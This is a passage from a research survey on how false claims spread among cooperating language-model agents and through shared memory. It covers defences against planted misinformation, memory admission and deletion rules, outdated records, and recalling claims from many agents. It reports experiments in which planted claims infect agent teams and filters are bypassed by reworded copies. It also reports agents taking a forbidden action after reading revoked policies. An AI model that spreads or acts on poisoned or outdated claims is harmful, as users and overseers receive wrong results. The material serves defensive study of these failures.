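| LangGraph, first | 0% | 58.3% | 85.8% | 85.0% |
| LangGraph, second | 1% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |

According to the paper's summary, the layer prevents infection in at least 89% of runs. That figure is an average for the low-intervention policy and includes a rate of only 58.3% for LangGraph. Stricter policies did better overall but needed more computing and time.

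In the last row, verifying every yellow claim made no difference, and Xie and colleagues do not explain why. Two unrelated defences got almost the same result there, with 77.5% and 79.2% of runs uninfected. In roughly a fifth of these runs, the claim may have reached the final output by a route that none of the defences covered.

### Why detection needs blocking

To see which parts of the layer matter, Xie and colleagues removed them one at a time under the strict policy. When the layer did not split messages into claims, 40.0% of runs stayed clean. Without screening and verification, 14.4% did. Detecting false claims without blocking or returning them barely helped, with 3.1% of runs staying clean compared with 2.2% with no defence. That version also used the most computing of those compared.

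The 40.0% result has a standard deviation of 49 points, as does any yes-or-no outcome that occurs 40% of the time. This spread therefore does not show that the result is unstable, though the researchers treat it as a reason for caution.

The low-intervention policy sends yellow claims on with only a tag, yet it kept 89% of runs clean on average. The ablation suggests that tags do little. If so, the first comparison must have marked most of the planted claims red, which would require the confirmed record to contain facts that contradicted them. The researchers built the knowledge base for their verification step themselves, and a team working on an unfamiliar subject may have much less to compare against. The other possible explanation is that the tags worked better than the ablation suggests. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

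Self-review, in which each agent reread and revised its message before sending it, was much weaker. On average, only about 6% of runs with disguised claims stayed clean.

Filters had the opposite problem of blocking the planted claim but leaving little usable output. Xie and colleagues adapted AGrail, a safety program for agents, to check each message and replace it with a placeholder if it seemed unsafe. On average, 79% of final outputs were free of the planted claim, but only 11% were also usable. With the strict version of the layer, 94% were free of the claim and 93% were also usable. In LangGraph with the first disguise, the filter kept 90% of runs uninfected but produced no usable output in any of them.

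Replacing a whole message removes the work along with the error. If the Researcher's message contains ten figures and one is wrong, the Analyst loses all ten and has nothing to calculate. An empty report contains no false claims, so it counts as uninfected. The loss is clearest with plain claims, which infected at most 5% of undefended AutoGen runs on any task. With the filter, only 8.3% of runs ended in a usable, uninfected output. A program that restricted which agent could act next had a similar problem, because 76% of its outputs were uninfected but only 16% were usable. Neither result is strong evidence of how well these tools do the jobs their developers designed them for.

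### When the confirmed record is wrong

The layer judges new claims by comparing them with old ones, so one mistaken confirmation can do lasting harm. Suppose it confirms the false figure of $71.2 billion. When another agent later reports the correct $63.1 billion, the layer marks that claim red and sends it back with the false figure as evidence. It also marks "costs exceeded $70 billion" green because the record implies it.

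When Xie and colleagues tested the first comparison, the small model they used wrongly marked 2.3% of unsupported claims green, and 80% of its green labels were correct. These percentages are consistent with five green labels, four of them correct, in a test set of only 52 claims, so the true rates are very uncertain. If 2.3% is right, a team that produces 100 unsupported claims has about a 90% chance of at least one false confirmation. A larger version of the model marked no unsupported claims green in the same test. GPT-4o-mini, which the layer uses for deeper verification, wrongly approved 20.5% of them, though in that role it also retrieves evidence.

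A dependence record makes such a mistake reversible. The basic idea comes from truth maintenance systems, which researchers developed in the 1970s and 1980s to track the reasons for each conclusion in a reasoning program. To undo the false confirmation, a program would withdraw the $71.2 billion, follow the links to the 8.3% and the statement that costs are rising, and remove their green status. It would also have to reopen claims it had rejected for conflicting with the false figure, so the record must cover rejections as well. Xie and colleagues' graph contains the links this requires, but they report no experiment in which they withdrew a confirmed claim.

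*Grounded Continuation* (2026) proves that its procedure removes exactly the withdrawn claim and everything recorded as depending on it, even when claims depend on one another in a circle. The proof does not cover unrecorded links, and the record must also show how sources combine. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) gives the example of a conclusion Z drawn from sources X and Y. If Z needs both sources, it should be removed when X is withdrawn, but it should stay if Y is enough by itself. A program that has recorded only that Z "depends on X and Y" cannot tell which case applies and has to check Z again.

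The weak point of origin labels is that language models do not reliably record what their conclusions are based on. *Keep Your Receipts* found that rerunning the model does not recover the missing reasons, and that summaries based on a withdrawn source can stay in place without mentioning that source. It recommends breaking an agent's output into narrow claims, each with its own evidence. A program can automatically record some links, such as which messages an agent had read, but these show only what might have influenced a claim.

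*TRACE* (2026) checks statements that new information might undermine instead of deleting them outright. One model searches broadly for these statements, and another decides which of them no longer hold. For example, a changed destination can invalidate a travel recommendation, but a later conversation about trains does not. Both models will still miss some hidden dependencies.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that when agents do record their reasons, using those records is nearly as safe as checking everything, and needed 37% fewer verification calls in its main test. Agents can also withdraw a claim without erasing it. As *PACMI* (2026) points out, a replaced record can still be the right answer to a question about the past. In the financial team, the $71.2 billion figure should stay in the log, marked as withdrawn, so that an auditor can see why last year's report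 said that costs had risen.

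## Filtering and deleting stored experience

Besides single claims, an agent can store records of its past tasks to use as examples for later ones. Each record contains the task and what the agent did, such as the code it wrote and the answer it got. When a new task arrives, a program finds the records of the most similar tasks and adds them to the model's input. The agent then tends to imitate them.

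Imitation makes errors harder to trace because the agent copies a method rather than a figure. Suppose the Analyst once read a company's total expenses instead of its cost of goods sold, and saved the task. A request for another company's costs retrieves this record, and the Analyst reads the same wrong line in the new filing. This produces a different number, so searching for the old one won't find the error. If the team saves this task too, the next request retrieves two consistent examples of the wrong method.

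Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. To measure the damage from stored mistakes, they gave a driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, and the agent immediately did better. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened as it completed more tasks, as one would expect if stored mistakes lead to further mistakes.

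### What to store

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, an older model. The first writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records (2,392 tasks, 100 starting examples, four retrieved per task). The second plans a car's path for the next three seconds (2,000 tasks, 180 starting examples, one retrieved per task). The third identifies the type of attack in network traffic (1,200 tasks, 100 starting examples, three retrieved per task).

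The researchers compared four admission policies. The first, a fixed memory, keeps the starting examples and adds nothing. The second stores every task. The third uses a language model as a filter. The fourth stores only tasks that the agent got right, which a program checked against the known answers. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| Admission policy | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
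|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Model as filter | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Filter based on correct answers | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for the first two agents and made no real difference for the third, where the gap was three tasks. This may be partly because the agents differed in how often they were right to begin with. When the health-records agent stored everything, 87% of its new records contained a wrong answer, compared with 40% for the intrusion-detection agent.

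The model filter nearly doubled accuracy on health records, although it was very lenient and relied only on the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. The final size of the memory implies that the filter admitted about 1,780 tasks, but the agent answered only about 750 correctly, so at least 58% of the new records were wrong. Perhaps the filter helped by keeping out runs that had ended without an answer. For the driving agent, a separate model judged each path, and the result was worse than with a fixed memory.

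The filter based on correct answers shows what a near-perfect check could achieve. Xiong and colleagues meant it to represent a human reviewer, but a team that already had the answers wouldn't need the agent. In practice, running code or checking a proof comes closest to such a filter.

### Deleting by use and by usefulness

Xiong and colleagues then added rules for deleting records. The first rule looks at recent use and deletes a record if

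uses since the last clean-up ≤ a

The second looks at usefulness. It deletes a record that at least five tasks have used if

successful tasks that used it / all tasks that used it ≤ b

For the health-records agent, clean-ups ran every 200 tasks, and *a* was 0, so one use was enough to keep a record from being deleted. The threshold *b* was 0.7 when the program judged success from the correct answers and 0.3 when the model judged it.

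Suppose one record contains code that counts the patients who received a certain drug. Eight tasks have used it, three of them since the last clean-up, and five of the eight ended with the right answer. The first rule keeps the record because it has been used more than 0 times since the last clean-up. The second deletes it because its share of successes, 5/8 or 0.625, is too low. If six of the eight tasks had succeeded, the share would be 0.75 and the record would stay. If the model evaluator wrongly counted seven as successes, the share would be 0.875, far above that evaluator's threshold of 0.3.

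The researchers also combined the two rules. Their formula multiplies the conditions, so a record would have to meet both to be deleted, and the record in the example would stay. The reported memory sizes don't fit this formula. On health records, with correct answers as the standard, deletion by recent use left 302 records in memory, deletion by usefulness left 784, and the combination left 248. Requiring both conditions would leave more records than either rule alone, so the experiment must have deleted records that met either condition, which would include the one in the example.

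| Evaluator | Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | None | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Model | Recent use | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| Model | Usefulness | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Model | Combined | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% |
| Correct answers | None | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Correct answers | Recent use | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Correct answers | Usefulness | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
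| Correct answers | Combined | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |

Deletion based on recent use removed 60 to 85% of the records and never lowered scores by more than 1.5 points. It is a good way to save space but a poor defence against spreading errors, because when a mistake is copied in many tasks, its record is used often and therefore kept.

Deletion by usefulness raised accuracy for all three agents when the program judged success from the correct answers. This memory admitted only tasks with right answers, so the gains can't come mainly from removing wrong ones. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted records looked as similar to new tasks as the records that were kept, but led to much less similar outputs. A correct record can still be a bad example. For instance, code that counts patients may mislead an agent that has to count hospital visits.

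Five uses are a small sample for judging a record. If the tasks that use a record succeed 80% of the time, there is a 26% chance that three or fewer of the first five succeed, in which case the rule would delete a good example.

### Why the evaluator decides the outcome

When the model was the evaluator, deletion by usefulness lowered the intrusion-detection agent's accuracy by 7.6 points. Without deletion, about 728 of the agent's 1,200 answers were right, and the evaluator approved 983. With deletion, only 637 were right, yet the evaluator must have approved at least 1,015, because the memory ended up larger, at 1,115 records. Deletion probably kept the examples that led to answers the evaluator approved, whether or not those answers were correct.

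The same evaluator decided which records to admit and which to keep, so its mistakes counted twice. Let u be the share of a record's tasks that really succeed, s the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and g the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The record's expected score is

u × s + (1 − u) × g

Suppose the evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. A good record with a u of 0.9 scores 0.89 on average, and a bad one with a u of 0.3 scores 0.83. The evaluator reduces a difference of 0.6 to 0.06, which chance easily hides when only five tasks have used each record. In general, it multiplies the difference by s − g, the gap between the two acceptance rates. If it accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones, bad records score higher than good ones.

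*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later single-agent system with a similar deletion rule. Updating the memory during the test raised average success by 4.2 to 6.0 points over a fixed memory for three sizes of the Qwen3 model. Most of the gain came from one of the two benchmarks. The updates also added new records and let the agent retry failed tasks, so the contribution of deletion is unknown. Cao and colleagues report that storing lessons from every run often did worse than storing them only from successful runs. They suggest that a single failed run often doesn't show what went wrong.

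### Replacing failures with rules

*Let Them Sleep* tries to learn from failures by looking at several together. Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues (2026) took the idea from theories of human sleep, in which the brain replays recent events, keeps the pattern and lets the details go. Their program runs a clean-up, or sleep cycle, after every ten tasks and whenever the failure rate jumps:

1. It groups recent failures that resemble one another.
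2. It writes one short rule for each group.
3. It deletes the records from which it derived the rule.
4. It lowers the strength of older rules unless something has reinforced them, and drops those that fall below a threshold.
5. It extends a rule to a whole category of tasks once it has held in three contexts, and to all tasks once it has held in five.

A rule's strength falls by a fixed proportion each period. If it starts at 1 and loses a fifth of its current strength each period, it falls to 0.41 after four periods, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove it.

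Chauhan and colleagues adapted the method to three settings. Accuracy on questions about long conversations rose by 7.6 points to 72.8%, and the memory ended with 472 records instead of 675. A version that replaces outdated facts gained 11.9 points on a measure of consistency over time. In a simulation of software engineering, calibrated to the difficulty of real programming problems, the share of solved problems rose from 40.0% to 49.1%. This doesn't show that an agent with this memory would fix more real bugs. The gain was larger for harder problems, which may also reflect how the researchers built the simulation.

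The method failed on one long conversation in which the agent got 35% of the questions wrong. The program ran 21 sleep cycles and deleted 43% of the memory, and accuracy ended 19.5 points below that of an agent that deleted nothing. Chauhan and colleagues blame their assumption, "made too casually", that a memory involved in a failure had caused it. An outdated record can cause a failure, but an agent also fails because a question is hard.

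Suppose a program deletes any record that an agent used in a failed task, and the agent fails 35% of its tasks for reasons unrelated to its memory. A harmless record then has a 65% chance of surviving one use and a 12% chance (0.65⁵) of surviving five. If the agent fails only 5% of its tasks, the chance of surviving five uses is 77%. The rule therefore deletes the most records when tasks are hard, and it is most likely to delete the records that agents use most often. The method in *Let Them Sleep* may be less drastic, but it has a similar weakness because a rise in failures triggers additional clean-ups.

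### Finding out whether a record was to blame

Running the same task without a memory is one way to test whether that memory caused a failure. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without a memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one to look for the cause.

| Cause of the failure | Cases |
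|---|---|
| No link to any record | 171 |
| The record was wrong | 70 |
| The agent misused a valid record | 45 |
| The agent applied a valid record where it did not fit | 41 |
| The agent overlooked a better record | 28 |

A wrong record caused only one in five failures, even among failures selected because the memory appeared to be at fault. So deleting a record after each failure would usually remove a harmless or useful one. Agents also vary from one run to the next. When the researchers reran the agent without a memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved in most earlier attempts.

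Lee and colleagues therefore keep the original run and link each lesson to it. The agent can open the run when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failure. Across eight sets of tasks, this raised the average score to 90.2, from 87.0 with the same lessons alone and 79.5 with no memory. On tasks that the agent normally solved without a memory, it also reduced the failure rate from 6.5% to 4.5%. *Let Them Sleep* deletes the original runs, so an agent can no longer check whether a rule follows from them.

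Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, went further and discarded the rules. Their agent keeps its past runs, writes rules for the current task when that seems worthwhile, and deletes them afterwards. In four comparisons, deleting the rules gave success rates 3.3 to 28.0 points higher than storing them for reuse. The researchers argue that a faulty rule shapes the next run, from which the agent derives another faulty rule. Discarding rules doesn't remove their effects on stored runs, but it stops agents from applying an old rule directly to a task it doesn't fit.

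This result conflicts with the approach of *Let Them Sleep*, though neither study tested the other's design. Wang and colleagues kept the runs in both versions, whereas Chauhan and colleagues deleted the failures behind each rule. Keeping the runs seems safer for a team worried about errors, because the team can use them to rewrite a bad rule but can't recover a deleted run from a rule.

### Several agents, one store

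All these experiments tested single agents with their own memories. *Learning to Share* (Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) tested admission filters for three teams of agents that worked on the same task in parallel and could reuse one another's steps. The table shows accuracy with GPT-5.1 on two benchmarks of long tasks that require tools such as web search, with the average time per task in brackets.

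| Steps that the teams shared | AssistantBench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% (1,389 s) | 47.9% (1,005 s) |
| All | 23.0% (784 s) | 44.2% (967 s) |
| Those chosen by a language model | 25.7% (856 s) | 45.8% (853 s) |
| Those chosen by a trained filter | 26.7% (882 s) | 49.1% (792 s) |

Sharing saved a lot of time but had little effect on accuracy. On GAIA, which has 165 tasks, sharing everything reduced the number of tasks solved by about six, while the trained filter increased it by two. The filter helped a weaker model more, raising Qwen3-32B from 24.8% to 30.4% on GAIA. With ten teams, the same model went from 22.4% to 29.1%.

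The filter was rewarded for storing steps that a team later used in a run that earned at least some credit. But a record used in a success did not necessarily contribute to it, so the reward relies on the reverse of the mistaken inference from *Let Them Sleep*. The researchers planted no errors and emptied the store after each task, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a filter keeps out false claims over time.

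Judging claims by their usefulness may not identify false ones at all. Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *ConsistencyGate* that a wrong graduation year is as relevant, new and recent as the right one. Their filter for single agents asks a language model five times how strongly the source supports a fact, and admits the fact if the average score is at least 0.7. Half of the test facts were false. In two sets of real conversations, the filter reduced the false share of admitted facts to 34.1% and 36.7%. The reported rates imply that it admitted 15 of 50 false facts in the first set and 22 of 41 in the second, and rejected 21 of 50 and 3 of 41 correct ones. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers had already put the correct facts in the memory that the filter consulted.

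*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of truth in a shared memory. The researchers ran 100 scenarios with each of four models, including Claude Opus 5. In each scenario, six agents read fictional sources and proposed claims for a common store over six rounds. The same model then answered a question using only the store. The table shows the range across the models, with right answers given as a share of the scenarios that contained a true answer.

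| Admission policy | False answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 32 to 47% | 65 to 77% |
| Admit if cited sources support the claim and none visibly contradicts it | 34 to 45% | 62 to 77% |
| Let a language model decide | 19 to 45% | 40 to 78% |
| Require two independent sources | 11 to 18% | 17% |
| Require a recent, official, uncontradicted source | 6 to 9% | 58 to 65% |

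Requiring two sources blocked many false claims but even more of the true ones. The last policy did best by a wide margin, though it depended on the scenario providing an official source. It produced no correct answers in one group of scenarios that had no official source.

Both policies were also easy to fool. The two-source policy detected word-for-word copies but often counted a reworded copy as independent support, and 68% of the answers in those scenarios were false. The official-source policy rejected the reworded copies until the researchers labelled them as official documents, after which 70% of the answers were false. Independent support makes a claim more credible but can't establish that it is true. Even a version with a perfect record of who had copied whom admitted false claims 95% of the time when they had independent support.

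When a false claim was the only relevant one in the store, the model repeated it as fact in 97 to 99% of cases. Only 15% of answers gave the false version alone when a true claim was stored beside it. Deleting one of two conflicting claims can therefore do harm if the evaluator removes the true one.

Li and colleagues also tested how much agents added to the problem by rereading the store. With Claude Opus 5 and a store that admitted everything, preventing the agents from reading it reduced proposed claims from 8.3 to 2.2 per scenario, but the number of false records fell only from 28 to 27. Almost all the false records came from the agents' original sources, so in this experiment admitting a false claim the first time mattered far more than repeating it later. The researchers didn't test whether repetition does more harm when a policy counts how many agents support a claim.

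A filter can also pass doubtful records to people. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) tested this on 120 proposed memories from agents' work logs, of which human reviewers judged 67 safe to store. A simple rule based on the number of sources and the scope of the claim stored 105, 39 of them wrongly. Their method, which checks whether the supporting observations share a source, prompt or tool, stored only 31, one of them wrongly. But it sent 83 to human reviewers and stored fewer than half of the safe memories by itself.

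An even simpler policy did better. It sent every memory without independent support to a person and applied the source-and-scope rule to the rest. The policy stored about 59 of the safe memories and two unsafe ones, and left 59 for review. Qi and colleagues then took 133 proposed memories from the logs of outside coding agents. Human reviewers found none of them safe to store automatically, but the method's verification step had passed 11. These were items such as standard program messages, file listings and notes on debugging a single task.

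## Outdated facts and copies that survive deletion

A record can be correct when an agent stores it and false a month later. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, gives the example of a user who tells an assistant on 1 January that they live in Boston, and on 1 February that they have moved to Austin. Checking where the Boston record came from won't reveal that it is outdated, because a record's link to its source stays correct even after a newer record has replaced that source (*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, 2026). The assistant should be able to say both where the user lives now and where they lived before.

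### Decay, expiry, invalidation and deletion

Developers treat outdated records in four main ways.

| Treatment | Trigger | Where does the user live now? | Where did they live before? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Age | Austin, until it fades too | Boston, if it still ranks high enough | Age is a poor guide to whether a fact still holds |
| Expiry | A date set in advance | Austin, if the date was right | No answer if expired records stay hidden | Few facts come with an end date |
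| Invalidation | A newer record | Austin | Boston | Every reader has to respect the mark |
| Deletion | A decision to remove the record | Austin | No answer | Nobody can undo it |

Decay gradually lowers a record's weight. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a system for long-running agents, halves a fact's confidence every 30 days by default:

confidence now = original confidence × 0.5^(age in days / 30)

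The system calculates this each time an agent reads the record, without changing the stored value. If both records start at 1, Boston's confidence is 0.26 on 1 March and Austin's is 0.52. Austin's confidence will always be about twice Boston's, because both fade at the same rate. But a year after the move, Austin's is down to 0.0002, although the user still lives there. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026), a study of memories stored inside a model's parameters, also objects to a single rate, because it either removes stable facts too early or keeps short-lived ones too long. The study's method chooses among five rates.

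Expiry suits facts with a known end, such as a one-time password. Setting the Boston address to expire with the lease would have removed it on time, but it would also have removed a correct address if the user had renewed. Decay and expiry both have the advantage of working even if the user never mentions the move.

An old fact can be marked invalid only when a new one replaces it. The method in *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) groups facts by what they describe, such as the user's home city, and links the old entry to the new one. Recognising a replacement is difficult. If the user moves from Boston to Austin and then back, a simple program that Vinayaka tested treats the second statement about Boston as a repeat of the first and leaves Austin as the current city.

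The format in which an agent sees old versions also matters. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a model answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when the history was written out in prose, but only 72 when it received separate dated versions, which showed it outdated values.

### When dropping old facts helps

Vinayaka separates judging which records are still valid from presenting them to the model that answers, two steps that memory systems usually combine. The test has 530 questions, each with 9 to 11 stored records. Some records are irrelevant, and the others include simple updates, expired facts and facts that change back. Vinayaka compared three ways of presenting the same records to the same model: all without labels, all with validity labels, or only those that the labels marked as useful for the question.

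When the labels were perfect, dropping outdated records raised accuracy on 204 of the questions by 0.19 to 0.23, compared with showing all records unlabelled. Vinayaka then replaced a growing share of the labels with random wrong ones. At the lowest reliability tested, dropping records lowered accuracy by about 0.18 for all three models. Dropping records broke even when between 67% and 76% of the labels were correct, depending on the model.

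A second run with GPT-4o-mini also tested keeping everything with labels. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with no labels.

| Correct labels | Drop outdated records | Keep everything, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.181 | +0.157 |
| 83% | +0.074 | +0.054 |
| 74% | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| 61% | −0.098 | −0.118 |
| 55% | −0.123 | −0.118 |

Keeping every record with wrong labels therefore did about as much harm as dropping records, because the labels steered the model away from the right answer even though it was always available. Dropping records caused a loss of 0.12 in this run and 0.18 in the first, which also shows that the harm depends heavily on which labels are wrong.

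The gain from dropping records also depends on the kind of error. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5, Vinayaka introduced one kind at a time. With 20% errors, the gain was 0.180 when the errors kept outdated facts, but only 0.047 when they removed current ones. With 40% errors, the first figure fell to 0.107 and the second to −0.033. This difference may explain why a rule-based program with 81% correct labels raised accuracy by at most 0.03, less than random errors at that rate would suggest.

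Vinayaka advises developers to calibrate first by trying both methods on questions with known answers, and to drop outdated records only if that gives more right answers. On other questions, across six levels of label error, this rule reached an accuracy of 0.655, compared with 0.641 for always dropping and 0.569 for never dropping. The rule is more a safeguard against very bad labels than a general improvement. Compared with always dropping, it gained 11 answers at the worst error level and two at the next worst, but lost four at a level where it wrongly chose to keep everything, for a net gain of nine answers out of 612.

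The data are synthetic, with sentences built from templates and mostly random label errors. On 100 questions from a published benchmark, dropping records raised accuracy by only 0.03, which could be chance. The program left records out of individual answers without erasing them, and it kept old ones for questions about the past, so it could still report that the user had lived in Boston. Permanent deletion would do worse on such questions.

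### A rule for deleting a record

These results suggest weighing the two possible mistakes against each other. Let p be the probability that a record is wrong, K the harm of keeping a wrong record, and L the harm of losing a right one. Keeping the record has an expected harm of p × K, and deleting it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × L. Deletion is better if

p × K > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as p > L / (K + L).

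Suppose the user has mentioned a new job in Austin but not a move, and the assistant estimates a 70% chance that the Boston address is out of date. It uses the address only for deliveries. A parcel sent to the wrong city costs $20 to redirect, and deleting a correct address costs $5 in delays while the assistant asks for it again. Keeping the address has an expected cost of $14 (0.7 × 20), and deleting it has an expected cost of $1.50 (0.3 × 5). The assistant should delete it, as it should whenever the chance that the address is out of date is above 20%.

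This simple rule wrongly treats an outdated record as worthless. Boston is still the right answer to the question about the past, and deletion loses that answer whether or not the user has moved. If the answer is worth $30, perhaps because the user will need it for a tax return, deletion costs $31.50 and the assistant should keep the record. Marking the record as invalid is better than keeping it unchanged or deleting it, because this stops the deliveries to Boston and preserves the history, at an expected cost of only $1.50.

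Sharing a record can lower the threshold for taking it out of use. If ten agents would each send a parcel to the wrong city, K rises to $200, but L may stay at $5 if one agent can ask the user and tell the others. The threshold then falls from 20% to about 2.4%.

### Marked as invalid but still in use

Like other labels, an "invalid" mark doesn't always change what agents do. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory products pairs of policies, one old and one new. In one pair, the old policy allowed a software release after a single review and the new one did not. Two products, one of them only with a non-default setting, returned the old policy even though they had marked it as invalid, and ranked it above the new one every time. Agents running on nine models then took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

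Telling the agents to disregard replaced policies only reduced this to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was old. Filtering out marked records before the agents read anything reduced it to zero.

However, a filter can't remove an unmarked record. When the researchers supplied both policies as ordinary text, Graphiti marked the old one in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep did not make its marks available to applications. The other three products marked none. Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that also looks for conflicting records and withholds the older one. When it had no dates, an early version went by the order of the search results. With one product, it withheld the current policy and raised the rate of forbidden actions from 0 to 100%. The final version keeps both records if it can't determine which is older.

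The filter also failed after an agent had acted on the old policy and saved its decision, because the decision was a new record that was not marked as outdated. When a program wrote the decision directly into the store, later agents took the forbidden action in 72 to 83% of cases, even with the filter on. The rate was 8 to 13% when decisions went through Graphiti's normal processing, which left only 22 of 358 active. Teams that deliberately log their agents' decisions are closer to the direct-write case.

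In another test, an executor, a reviewer and a planner shared one store. When the executor chose the forbidden action, the reviewer chose it too in 96.3% of cases, although it answered a separate question and never saw the executor's proposal. When the executor saved nothing, the reviewer still made the same choice in 81.7% of cases, so most of the agreement came from reading the same outdated policy. When the filter applied to all three agents, none chose the forbidden action in 810 runs.

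### Copies that deletion misses

Deleting the Boston record removes one copy. A summary may already describe the user as living on the East Coast, and a search index may still contain a numerical version of the deleted text. A calendar agent may have set the user's meetings to Eastern time, and a tax agent may have concluded that the user owes tax in Massachusetts. A search for "Boston" would find neither. In Wang and colleagues' formal model, deleting only the original record leaves everything derived from it unchanged.

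Research has paid little attention to this problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving records and 200 with writing them, but only 66 deal with forgetting and 27 with rollback, which means undoing the effects of a bad record. The counts cover a selected set of publications, so they don't show how many products support forgetting or rollback.

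Ding and colleagues add that the usual form of forgetting is decay, which leaves the record in the store, where a suitable query can still find it. They also describe a conflict between tracing and deleting. A log that nobody can alter is ideal for tracing a claim but makes true deletion impossible. Summaries, in contrast, can destroy the links a deletion needs to follow.

### What a full recall needs

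Recalling a claim from a population takes four steps:

1. A program follows the recorded links from the outdated record to every copy and every conclusion that depends on it.
2. It notifies every agent that holds one of these, including agents that are offline, and they stop using it.
3. Agents recheck each dependent claim and then remove it, rebuild it or restore it. The tax agent has to recalculate, but the user's name in the same summary can stay.
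4. Someone asks questions that would reveal a surviving copy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring this separately from task success, because an agent can complete a task while a deleted fact still influences its answer.

The notice should remain in place afterwards, because an agent that has simply deleted the Boston record can't recognise the claim as outdated when another agent repeats it. Suppose a recall reaches 990 of 1,000 agents, and each agent reads four others. If the claim spread as fast as Xie and colleagues' codeword, it could go from the ten agents the recall missed to hundreds after four or five rounds.

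Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested most of these steps within a memory store. Their system first withdraws every affected item, then rebuilds what it can and returns only the items that pass a check. After a deletion, a correction or a change to a software interface, six existing memory systems left 70 to 94% of affected items in use. MemoRepair left none, but this follows from its design, because the researchers gave it a complete record of which items depended on which.

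The system recovered more useful memory after a correction than after a deletion. On one set of tasks, it restored 45.1% of potentially repairable items after a correction and 22.4% after a deletion. On another, the figures were 33.1% and 5.1%. Rebuilding is easier when there is a new fact to build on, so a recall should send out the new fact ("Austin") as well as withdraw the old one ("Boston").

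Missing links quickly weaken a recall. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of affected items stayed in use, and with 5% removed, 61.8% did. These figures fit the formula

share missed = 1 − (1 − share of links lost)^19

It is as if the program could reach each item only through an unbroken chain of about 19 links.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that drew conclusions from 24 facts, six of them wrong at first. When they corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, later answers were 90.7% accurate, compared with 99.6% when they also removed the conclusion. But only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong, and the rest often had enough support from other facts.

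When a language model recorded only the facts that supported each conclusion, its records missed up to half of the dependent conclusions, but the repair program still found 95 to 100% of the wrong ones. With the same number of links chosen at random, it found only about two thirds. In live runs, repairs based on selective records needed 44 to 57% fewer recalculations than those based on complete records. Selective records did not save computing overall, because one model used about 100,000 tokens per run to record the links and saved only about 2,500 in repairs. There are also few recalculations to skip when each step depends on the one before it. In a test with such chains, 94 to 100% of the dependent conclusions changed.

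*Keep Your Receipts* tests the removal of real errors from an agent's knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The agent built the graph from 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of them from papers that had since been retracted. Before any clean-up, 32.2% of searches returned something that no longer had adequate support. Deleting the facts taken directly from the retracted papers reduced this only to 28.0%. Using the agent's records of which evidence was sufficient for each item reduced it to 0.8%. Removing every summary that drew on a retracted paper reduced it to 0.4%, and the searches still found 99.9% of the valid results.

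Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers would not have shown what to remove, because even two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items. Leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248. The evidence records made up about a quarter of the text the model wrote while building the graph and cost an estimated $0.30. But the study judged support by asking a model whether it would still reach the same conclusion, so a claim the model had learned in training could pass without any valid source.

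These tests all used a single store. *TRACE* covers the private memory of an agent that rejoins a team after an absence. Restoring all of its old memory brings back outdated facts, while starting with an empty memory loses valid ones. In one test, checking the old records against the team's changes kept 93 to 98% of valid information and rejected 98 to 99% of outdated information. But two of the three models answered slightly more questions correctly with an empty memory than with the checked records. In another test, accuracy fell from 73% to 43% for longer absences. The results held steady with 4 to 32 other agents in the team, but only one agent returned at a time. Neither TRACE nor the other experiments tested withdrawing a claim from many agents that held private copies and had continued to exchange messages.

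## What has been tested in simulated societies and large agent networks

In some experiments with larger populations, agents play human users of a social network. Researchers give each agent an age, a personality and a set of friends, and test fact-checking as a policy for people. These simulations can show how the shape of a network changes a countermeasure's effect. But an agent told to behave like a careless extravert shares a story for reasons that don't arise in a team writing a financial report, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how readily working agents adopt an error.

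In other experiments, agents do a task or judge a claim without role-playing as people, and an error or bad habit spreads through their own output. These experiments give direct evidence about agents, but so far only for a few narrow tasks.

### Fact-checking for simulated people

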